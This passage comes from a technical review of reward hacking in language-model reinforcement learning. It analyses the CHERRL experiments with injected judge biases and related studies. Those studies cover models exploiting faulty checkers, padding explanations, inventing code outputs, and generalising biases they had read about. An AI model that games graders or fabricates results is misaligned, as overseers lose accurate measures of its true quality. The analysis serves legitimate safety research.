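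The odds ratio doesn't measure how soon a model in training finds the bias. If we divide the self-praise counts in the example by ten, leaving 2 successful and 5 unsuccessful answers with self-praise out of the same 1,000, the ratio barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.60. The estimate also becomes very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.1, so we could hardly tell from it whether the shortcut helps or hurts.

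The size of the bonus is another reason to suspect that self-praise was rare. In the example, 29% of the answers with self-praise succeed, compared with 41% of the others. Even if self-praising answers average 0.1 lower in clean score as a result, a bonus of 0.5 puts them well ahead of the rest of their group. GRPO should therefore reinforce self-praise almost whenever it appears, so a delay of more than 450 steps suggests that it rarely appeared.

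Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the policy never found the bias in two runs because polite closings are uncommon in instruction-following tasks and rigid formats are uncommon in answers to complex medical questions. But they don't compare the initial frequencies of the other six shortcuts with the onsets, although the counts behind each odds ratio would give those frequencies. A chat model tends to use the "feel free" and reassuring closings with patients anyway, so ranking the six runs by initial frequency might well give much the same order.

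Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of frequency. Researchers at the company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word per run. The story had no other listed requirements, so the word was tied to little else.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
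|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The order is what we would expect from frequency. Even "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories by step 100, so a rare shortcut can spread slowly and still be unsafe. The smallest percentages are rough because they represent only one, two and three stories out of 640. "Tuesday" is the rarest word, but it also fits a forest story worst. To include it, the policy began writing a different kind of story, with more iron, rivers and swords, while "copper" fit easily as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. Some of the delay may therefore come from how hard the word is to use.

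### Frequency multiplied by acceptance

Lyu and colleagues, whose maths judges wrongly accepted certain empty answers, deliberately varied how often the policy wrote such answers. They fine-tuned the policy on data containing 14 patterns of empty answer, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that every pattern had each share once. The rotation breaks any natural link between how often the policy writes a pattern and how easily the pattern fools the judge.

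Their predictor is exposure, the pattern's frequency before reinforcement learning multiplied by the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1.2% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time starts with 256 × 0.012 × 0.9, or about 2.8 rewarded answers per step. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited had:

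- the highest exposure in all 12 runs;
- the highest acceptance rate in 6;
- the highest frequency in 2.

Exposure also predicted the step at which exploitation began, with a rank correlation of −0.84, compared with −0.51 for frequency alone. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation.

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, choosing each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure had either lower frequency or lower acceptance. In all six, the policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first. In two of them, that pattern was about a quarter less common than the other, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

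CHERRL gives the bonus whenever its second judge detects the shortcut, so acceptance should be close to 100% for every bias. If exposure works the same way in CHERRL, the differences in onset should be mainly due to frequency.

These runs also suggest that a policy can find a shortcut that doesn't occur in good answers. Lyu and colleagues label an answer as one of the patterns only if it contains no real mathematical work and no final answer in the required box. Such an answer can't pass their correctness check, so the odds ratio between the patterns and success is zero. The policy still exploited a pattern within 300 steps in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems.

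On easy problems, where fooling the judge brings a smaller advantage, the policy never learned to do it, even when a pattern started with as many as 9.4 rewarded answers per step. Prime Intellect found something similar when it rewarded the word "silver" and kept the prompts the same but changed how it scored the requirements. When an answer had to pass every requirement to earn any credit, which the policy almost never managed, the word appeared in half of the answers at step 38. When each of seven requirements earned partial credit and the policy could improve steadily, this took until step 77. The word was equally common before training in both cases, so the delay must depend partly on what else the policy can gain by learning.

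Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that rare trigger phrases spread during arithmetic training if they appeared with correct answers and faded if they appeared with wrong ones. It is therefore plausible that the link with success that Wang, Hao and colleagues propose affects how soon a model finds the bias, though their six runs can't establish this. The link probably matters most when the bias earns little more reward than an honest answer, which is not the case with a bonus of 0.5.

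### Different policies and repeated runs

Frequency works well for comparing shortcuts within one policy, but it poorly predicts which of two policies will start cheating first. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on coding problems with a known loophole. In one set-up, the policy could write its own test function for the grader to run, and in the other it could hard-code the expected outputs for the examples in the prompt. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat.

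A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point than one that cheated less. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem also moved the onset for the same starting policy. Sampling more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, as the formula above suggests. A feature present in 0.1% of answers appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 but in 6.2% of groups of 64.

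The onset also varied between repeated runs of the same set-up. For each of eight set-ups, Deng and colleagues ran training ten times, then used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average. Each onset in the CHERRL table comes from a single run, and single runs should vary more than medians of five. Onsets may vary more or less in rubric training than in coding, but on this evidence the onsets at steps 68, 91 and 116 could easily come in a different order in a repeat. The gap between those three and the self-praise runs is much too large for a repeat to reverse.

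A policy may also learn what the reward favours before acting on that knowledge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses direct probes to estimate how far a policy has internalised the proxy reward at each point in training. Policies with higher probe scores tended to start cheating earlier, even among those that hardly cheated when probed, and the scores rose about 40 steps before the cheating did. Counting shortcuts in the policy's answers would miss this early stage.

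### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing CHERRL logs could provide a first check, because Wang, Hao and colleagues also trained policies on both datasets without any bonus. If good answers tend to contain the shortcut, it should become more common in those runs. If it doesn't, the proposed mechanism isn't at work, whatever the odds ratio is.

A proper test would vary a phrase's frequency independently of its link with success. Experimenters could fine-tune the policy to end 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of its answers with a neutral phrase. For each frequency, they would make three versions of the fine-tuning data, with the phrase attached to the best answer to a prompt, a random one or the worst. Three training runs from each of the nine resulting policies would make 27 runs, all with the same rubric, grader and bonus.

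A policy shown the phrase only on its best answers during fine-tuning might learn to use it on easy prompts instead. The experimenters would therefore have to sample each starting policy and measure how often it uses the phrase and how strongly the phrase is linked with success within each prompt's group. If frequency explains how soon a policy finds the bias, the onset should come much earlier at a frequency of 4% than at 0.3% and hardly differ between the three versions. If the link with success explains it, the versions should differ clearly even at the same frequency. Repeating the test with a much smaller bonus would show whether the link matters more in that case.

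### When the policy already knows about the biases

In all these experiments, the policy has to find the bias by producing it and being rewarded, unless fine-tuning has planted it first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites a result from *Countdown-Code* (2026), an environment where models can tamper with the check on their answers. When about 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating, the behaviour returned in later reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat there without any such examples. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed them, but with them it cheated in up to about 96% of its answers.

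A model can also learn about a bias from text that describes it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that Anthropic had designed to test whether auditors could discover its hidden aim of pleasing reward models. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models. For example, recipes supposedly score higher if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and answers about sport score higher if they ask for the user's favourite team.

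The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one to the other. For each prompt, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled six answers from the model. For four of them, they instructed it to maximise the reward model's score and started its reasoning with a plan to exploit the biases. They counted how many biases each answer exploited, then paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. They held out five biases by removing any example in which one of the five was present or could have applied.

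The researchers tested the model on five of the biases used in DPO and on the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO increased exploitation of both sets, though it was designed not to reward the held-out biases, which the model had only read about. The model seems to have learned a general habit of doing what reward models are said to reward, and to have taken the details from the documents. A model with this habit doesn't need to find each bias by chance, so the initial frequency of a shortcut may greatly understate the risk.

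When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate only the high-scoring answers, instead of using DPO, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the model passed up a chance to use a held-out bias, and by imitating these the model would learn to do the same. With DPO, the model learns from the difference between two answers, so it learns nothing about a held-out bias that neither answer uses.

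This experiment shows that knowledge of a bias can carry over into behaviour. It doesn't show how much sooner a policy in GRPO would find a bias it had read about, because it doesn't measure when exploitation begins and its training pairs came mostly from a model told to exploit biases. The carry-over was also weaker for biases that the model met only in its prompt. In that test, the model read several news articles, one of which attributed a preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The model then answered a question about an unrelated article. Training widened the gap between how often the model followed a reward model's preference and how often it followed anyone else's by 11 percentage points in the version based on Claude Haiku. For Llama the increase was small, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

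## How fast the biased behaviour spreads once found

Policies in CHERRL usually adopted the shortcut quickly once they had found the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues report that in five of the six runs with reward hacking, the share of answers with the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the VerInstruct run that rewarded a three-part format.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 40% is a relative increase or percentage points. A relative increase would be much weaker, taking a share from 20% to only 28%. Percentage points seem more likely, because the paper calls the growth a "rapid surge" and the share in the HealthBench lexical run rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

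### Two measures of exploitability

Wang, Hao and colleagues define exploitability as the growth of the proxy reward after the onset, but they mostly compare runs by the growth of the shortcut's share. The two measures are related:

average proxy reward − average clean reward = α × share of answers that earn the bonus

If the share rises from 20% to 60%, the proxy reward gains 0.12 with a bonus of 0.3 and 0.40 with a bonus of 1.0, even though the policy's behaviour changed equally fast in both cases. A falling clean reward can also hide part of the gain. The share is therefore better for comparing bonuses of different sizes.

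The biased judge, a language model, awards the bonus, but a set of fixed text-matching rules counts the shortcut. When dating the onset, Wang, Hao and colleagues also count the shortcut only among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, which can inflate its share. An answer that earns a bonus of 0.5 needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while any other answer needs 0.99. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers contain the shortcut, and that 60% of all answers have a clean score above 0.49 and 5% above 0.99. Then 60 answers with the shortcut and 45 without it qualify, so the measured share is 57% although the true share is 10%.

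It isn't clear whether the growth figures use this restricted count, but the onset thresholds allow a rough check. In the HealthBench lexical run, the gap between the two rewards had reached 0.12 by step 95, so at least 24% of all answers were receiving the bonus. This fits well with the reported share, which passed 20% at step 93 and 40% at step 103. In the format run, the gap seems to have stayed below 0.08 until step 301, so fewer than 16% of answers were receiving the bonus before then. Yet the reported share had passed 20% at step 171 and 25% at step 224. Either the restricted count inflated the share, or the rules counted some answers that the judge didn't reward.

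### Was the format harder to write?

Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the format spread slowly because it is hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. To test this, they gave the model each bias as an explicit instruction and had the biased judge decide whether the answer complied. In 300 trials per bias, the model succeeded 100% of the time for lexical bias, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. The margin of error on the 66% is about 5 points, so the format is harder for this model to write on request.

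It is less clear that this explains the slow spread, because only one run was slow. With four types of bias, the slowest to spread would also have the lowest success rate one time in four by chance.

The other five runs offer a further, rough check on speed. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated each onset with 12 combinations of thresholds, from a reward gap of 0.08 and a shortcut share of 15% up to a gap of 0.12 and a share of 30%. They use the distance between the earliest and latest dates to judge how precise the onset is, but it also reflects speed, since a shortcut that spreads fast passes all the thresholds within a few steps.

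| Run | Success when asked | Steps between earliest and latest onset |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | 100% | 4 |
| HealthBench self-praise | 95% | 6 |
| HealthBench tone | 98.67% | 11 |
| VerInstruct self-praise | 95% | 14 |
| VerInstruct lexical | 100% | 46 |
| VerInstruct format | 66% | 142 |

The format run is slow by this measure too, but among the other five runs the rank correlation between success rate and speed is zero. This may be weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because those success rates range only from 95% to 100%, and the VerInstruct lexical run already had some background use of the rewarded word.

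The size of the difference is also hard to explain. With a bonus of 0.5, the lexical share on HealthBench grew by about 2.2 points per step, roughly 30 times as fast as the format share, which grew by about 0.07. If a third of attempts at the format fail, the average bonus per attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.33. This should slow the spread somewhat, but probably not by a factor of 30.

The dataset may be part of the reason. Lexical bias and self-praise both took longer to pass the thresholds on VerInstruct than on HealthBench. Format can't be compared this way because the policy never found it on HealthBench. VerInstruct prompts also contain their own instructions, and a three-part structure may break some of them. A model that can write the format when asked for nothing else might struggle to combine it with a good answer. The amount of data can also affect the speed. In *Debate Training Reduces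 Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), reward hacking developed faster when the policy trained on a random 20% of the original dataset, with all other settings unchanged.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) offers some independent support for the idea that difficulty matters. It describes a loophole in which the prompt gives away the answer. The model took longer to exploit the loophole when the hint was a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3 than when it was a direct answer such as 12. That delay could include the time needed to discover the loophole, so it doesn't separately measure how fast the behaviour spread afterwards.

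A better test would use one dataset and four formats that the policy can produce on request 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the time. The experimenters would fine-tune the policy to use each format equally often before training, so that rarity couldn't explain the result. If difficulty slows the spread, the share of responses that use a format should grow faster for easier formats.

### Changing the size of the bonus

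Wang, Hao and colleagues also measured how fast the shortcut spread under three bonus sizes. The table gives the number of steps its share took to grow.

| Bonus (α) | Format, 20% to 30% | Lexical, 20% to 40% | Lexical, 40% to 60% | Lexical, 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 143 | 11 | 9 | 20 |

They conclude that the speed hardly depends on the bonus. This holds when the bonus rises from 0.5 to 1.0. But with the smallest bonus, the lexical share took about 60% longer to rise, with nearly all of the extra time in the second half of the rise. Each figure comes from one run and could change in a repeat.

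The format figures are weaker evidence about exploitability than they look, because most of that growth came before the onset. With a bonus of 0.3, the share reached 30% at step 311, five steps before the onset at step 316. With a bonus of 1.0, 93 of the 143 steps came before the onset.

The three format runs are also suspiciously similar. They reached 20% almost together and 30% within one step of each other. The format may have been becoming more common for reasons unrelated to the bonus. If its share rose at the same rate in the run without a bonus, the early growth wasn't exploitation.

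### Why the bonus can cancel out

GRPO's normalisation limits how much earlier a larger bonus can make the biased behaviour start, and it may also limit how much faster a larger bonus can make it spread. This is an inference from the training method, and the CHERRL runs don't test it directly.

Suppose that eight answers to a prompt all have the clean score $c$ and that one of them earns the bonus. The mean is $c + \alpha/8$, so the rewarded answer is $7\alpha/8$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\alpha/8$, and the advantage is

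$$\frac{7\alpha/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\alpha/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The bonus size cancels. (The sample standard deviation, which the earlier examples use, gives 2.47 instead.)

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in training a model to recommend films. If a title's reward is the share of people who suggested it, a title that one of 40 people named earns 1/40. But when only one list in the group contains a rewarded title, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the title.

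The effect can seriously damage training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) trained agents on text-based household tasks, with a small extra reward based on how well they predicted what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, this extra reward could account for most of the difference in reward between attempts. Wang weighted it by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at all three weights, with no trend. (Advantages can exceed 2.65 here because each group pools up to 200 steps.) All three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

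When the clean scores differ, the earlier calculation for a single rewarded answer extends to any number of them. Let $s$ be the sample standard deviation of the clean scores within a group of eight, and let $q$ be the share of the group that earns the bonus. If the answers with the shortcut are on average as good as the rest, their average advantage is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-q)}{\sqrt{s^2 + \tfrac{8}{7}\,\alpha^2\,q(1-q)}}$$

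When the bonus is much smaller than the spread of clean scores, this is close to $\alpha(1-q)/s$, and doubling the bonus doubles the advantage. With a spread of 0.2 and one rewarded answer, for instance, a bonus of 0.02 gives an advantage of 0.09 and a bonus of 0.04 gives 0.17. When the bonus is much larger than the spread, $\alpha$ cancels almost completely. The bonuses in CHERRL lie between these extremes if the spread is 0.2:

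| Answers with the bonus | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | Equal clean scores, any α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 2.15 | 2.47 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 increases the advantage by 86% when one answer has the shortcut and by 50% when half of them do. This could be why a larger bonus made the lexical onset earlier but had less effect on the spread afterwards. It also suggests that we can't learn much about small biases from the sweep. With a bonus of 0.02 or 0.05, the behaviour might well spread at a speed that depends on the size of the bonus.

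Repeating the sweep without dividing by the standard deviation would test this explanation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division makes the advantage of a lone correct answer nearly three times smaller in a group of eight. The advantage from a lone bonus would then be 0.875α, which grows in proportion to the bonus. If the lexical share still rose from 20% to 60% in about 20 steps with both larger bonuses, normalisation wouldn't be the reason.

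### When one shortcut replaces another

The shortcut's advantage in each column of the table falls as the shortcut becomes more common, because more of the competing answers also earn the bonus. A different shortcut can then become more common than the first if it earns the bonus more reliably.

Lyu and colleagues saw this happen in their runs with two planted patterns. In four of those runs, the policy first exploited the more common pattern, although the judge accepted it 61% or 69% of the time, compared with 90% or 86% for the rarer one. In three of the four, the policy began to exploit the rarer pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and by step 300 it had replaced the first. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the rarer pattern, so that pattern could not spread.

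The same process could help a difficult format spread. If some versions earn the biased judge's bonus almost every time and others often fail, GRPO should favour the reliable versions, and the policy may gradually get better at earning the bonus. A 66% success rate before training therefore doesn't permanently limit how common the format can become.

### Larger policies

CHERRL trained policies of only one size, 4 billion parameters. If difficulty explains the slow format run, a larger model that can write the format reliably should adopt it much faster. A larger policy may also give good answers more consistently. That would reduce the spread of clean scores, so by the formula above, the same bonus would have a greater effect.

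Two studies of other kinds of reward hacking found less difference between policy sizes than this might suggest. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of how cheating spreads through coding runs and fitted it to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy. It predicted when cheating would reach half of a 4-billion-parameter policy's answers, with an average error of 11% in the median. The simulator started from the larger policy's initial behaviour, so the result suggests that the two sizes respond similarly to reward once a behaviour appears. The study doesn't test a behaviour that the smaller policy can't easily produce.

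Mahmoud and colleagues repeated one of their medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and the same weak grader. They used three stronger judges to check the criteria that the grader newly credited during training. The larger policies gave better answers, but the share of newly credited criteria that the stronger judges rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. These biases were the grader's own rather than injected, and most of them may have been easy for every policy to exploit. Testing the difficulty explanation would require giving a small and a large policy the same injected bonus for a format that the small one often gets wrong and the large one nearly always gets right.

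## How much true quality is lost

Every CHERRL policy that exploited the injected bias did worse on the benchmark for its training task than a policy trained without the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, which measures instruction following, and the HealthBench policies on HealthBench itself. They also ran two general benchmarks, WritingBench and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge to compare pairs of answers.

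| Training data and bias | Onset (step) | Task benchmark | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct: before training | – | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct: no bias | – | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct: lexical | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct: format | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| VerInstruct: self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| HealthBench: before training | – | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
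| HealthBench: no bias | – | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench: lexical | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench: tone | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench: self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The biased policies scored 3.0 to 11.3 points lower on the task benchmarks than the cleanly trained policies. On HealthBench, the policies with the lexical and tone biases still ended slightly above the untrained model, so they mainly missed out on the 4.6 points that clean training would have added. The self-praising HealthBench policy and all three biased VerInstruct policies ended below the untrained model, so training made these four worse than they were before.

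The smaller losses are uncertain. All the IFBench scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 300 (100 for clean training, 82 each for the lexical and format biases). If the benchmark has 300 prompts and we treat the scores as independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly 4 points. A 6-point loss could be chance, while the 9.6-point loss from self-praise probably isn't. Each score also comes from a single training run.

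### The most harmful bias took longest to find

On both datasets, self-praise had the latest onset and caused the largest loss. On VerInstruct, the last checkpoint of the lexical run was step 631, about 500 steps after onset. If the self-praise run was equally long, the policy had only about 150 steps after onset to exploit the bias, so extra time would not explain the larger loss.

Onset timing doesn't predict how much the other biases lower true quality. On VerInstruct, the policy began exploiting the format bias 185 steps later than the lexical bias, and both lowered quality by 6.0 points. On HealthBench, the tone bias had the earliest onset but lowered quality more than the lexical bias did. The pattern therefore seems specific to self-praise rather than to late onset in general.

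Self-praise may do more harm because it was associated with weak answers from the start, as its low odds ratio indicates, so rewarding it also reinforces those answers' other faults. It may also mislead the judge that gives the clean score, which is a language model too. If that judge gives credit for a claim that the answer meets every requirement, the policy gains more than the injected bonus. On IFBench, the added sentence could itself break an instruction, such as one about how the answer should end. Deleting the self-praise and scoring the answers again would show how much of the loss comes from that sentence alone.

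Whatever the reason, anyone who had stopped these runs at step 400 to check for reward hacking would have missed the most damaging bias.

### A benchmark that may share the bias

The self-praising VerInstruct policy did worst on IFBench but scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 after clean training. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone policies scored within 0.1 points of the clean one. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts happen to suit the preferences of the LLM judge that compares the answers.

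This is plausible, but the other results don't fully fit it. If the Arena-Hard judge rewarded self-praise, the HealthBench policy should have gained from it too, but its score fell to 8.5. Every biased policy lost points on WritingBench, although on HealthBench clean training accounted for 0.4 of the 0.5 points lost with the lexical and tone biases. All the Arena-Hard scores are also low, between 7.0 and 10.7, which leaves little room for a policy to get worse. Adding self-praise to ordinary answers and comparing the judge's scores before and after would test the explanation directly.

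HealthBench answers also need a grader, so a shortcut that misleads graders in general could make the loss of quality there look smaller than it is. To avoid this problem, researchers have used tasks where a program can calculate the correct reward.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained policies on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can tell whether the answer is right. They then added a fault to the checker that supplied the reward, while the exact checker kept track of true performance. They describe what can happen in three terms:

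- **Delay:** true performance stays below that of clean training for a while but eventually reaches a similar level.
- **Plateau:** it improves, then levels off well below clean training.
- **Collapse:** it eventually falls, usually to almost nothing.

The table gives the percentage of new problems that two policies answered correctly on a single attempt, after up to 500 steps of training.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
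|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers with a displayed equation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without a displayed equation | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
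| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Wrongful rejections did little lasting harm to Qwen because the policy could learn to avoid them. If the checker rejects displayed equations, the policy stops writing them and then learns arithmetic as usual. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

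OLMo is a partial exception. It ended 13.5 points below clean training when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random, and 8.9 points below when the checker required displayed equations. These gaps could be permanent, or they could be delays that would disappear with more than 500 steps of training.

Wrongful acceptances were much more harmful if the policy could learn to trigger them. With the near-miss fault, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Once all four answers to a problem earn the same reward, the policy has nothing left to learn from, so it plateaus. The "Certainly" policy, which opened its answers with that word and mostly continued with sound arithmetic, levelled off similarly.

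The "python" policy instead wrote code for the sum, then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637. The checker accepted this, so training reinforced invented results along with the keyword.

A plateau may leave more ability intact than single-attempt scores show. With 16 attempts per problem, the "Certainly" version of Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training. It could still solve nearly as many problems, but less reliably. OLMo had a larger gap, with 82.6% after "Certainly" training and 96.2% after clean training. After "python" training, Qwen solved only 4.0% even with 16 attempts.

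The broad pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### What the trigger brings with it

To find out why some keywords cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers with a given phrase were before the faulty training began. Their measure, conditional advantage, is the average advantage of those answers under the exact checker:

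$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the phrase $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would have if the reward were always correct. Suppose half the answers to every problem are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 60% of the answers with the phrase are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Unlike the odds ratio in CHERRL, conditional advantage compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem.

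The other measure is the initial trigger frequency, the share of answers that contain the phrase before training. Egashira and colleagues estimated both from 10,240 answers, then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases, one per run, as the trigger. They give four examples:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
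| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The policy rewarded for "to the result" used the phrase whenever it added a number, which is harmless in itself, and its performance plateaued. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated the prompt over and over and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same negative conditional advantage, but it was about half as common and disappeared during training. The policy then learned arithmetic nearly as well as with an exact checker.

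It isn't obvious why "let me verify" disappeared, since the checker accepted every answer that contained it. Perhaps right answers without the phrase became common so quickly that using it soon brought little extra reward. Each phrase also had only one run, so a repeat could turn out differently.

All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so "rare" means something different here than in the previous experiments. Fewer than 1% of the stories in Prime Intellect's test contained "Tuesday", and that word still spread. The results for "let me verify" don't show that a much rarer phrase with a much weaker link to quality would also disappear.

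Length was harder to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer whose length was within a certain interval, most runs were only delayed, and the checker accepted less than 30% of wrong answers throughout. With wider intervals, this share rose to about half, and some runs plateaued. The most harmful interval was close to the average answer length under clean training, so training was already moving the policy's answers toward it.

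This is only partly reassuring about length bias in LLM judges. A policy that must hit a narrow interval can easily overshoot it, but if a judge simply prefers longer answers, the policy can keep adding text and raise its score each time.

### Padding an explanation

Explanations are closer than sums to what rubric graders mark. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, such as an intern's attempt to email a file. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the type of data. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to try them all and work out exactly which features determine the decision.

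Suppose the rules block every email that sends passwords to a public website, whoever the sender is. A good explanation cites the features that determine the decision, which here are the passwords and the public website, and leaves out irrelevant ones such as the sender's role. The exact reward is therefore the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation cites), minus a penalty for excessive length or a wrong decision.

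One faulty checker tests only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes. When a policy was trained on this checker for 150 steps, its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the checker's own score ended at 0.940. In a second run, the true reward fell to 0.639. Two policies trained with the exact reward rose to 0.838 and 0.905.

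One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

but the faulty checker gave it 1.00. The explanations didn't get longer as the citations increased. In the first run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the word count fell from 65 to 57, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

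A checker that measured recall and ignored precision led to the same behaviour. The true reward ended at 0.692, while the checker's score ended at 0.974. Such a checker amounts to a rubric that lists points an answer should contain but doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. Graders in *RubricRobustness* barely reduced their scores for irrelevant sentences, so real rubrics could well have the same weakness.

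The padding also improved the policy's score on another test, which used 80 decisions from five real access policies it hadn't trained on. It cited nearly every relevant feature, and its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models compared, although the differences in that score are within the margin of error. Its precision was almost the lowest, but the combined score alone gave no sign that training had taught the policy to pad.

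### Selection error

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each faulty checker without any policy, on explanations whose true quality they knew. Some explanations were good, some were incomplete, some were padded, and others gave no reason or cited only irrelevant features. Selection error is the chance that a checker prefers the worse of two texts, counting a tie as half an error.

For example, suppose three explanations deserve scores of 1.0, 0.55 and 0. A checker that scores them 1, 1 and 0.4 ranks two of the three pairs correctly and ties the other. A tie counts as half an error, so the checker's selection error is 0.5/3, or about 17%. A checker that gives all three the same score has a selection error of 50%, the same as choosing at random.

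They also recorded whether the checker scored the texts too high or too low on average. They ran this test before training, on a single set of access rules, and again after the first set of training runs, on the kinds of rules used in training. The table shows the results of the second test, which includes the LLM judge, next to the true reward after training. The first test ranked the other checkers in almost the same order. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

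| Faulty checker | Selection error | Average error in score | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Asks only if the reasons are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
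| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Uses outdated access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

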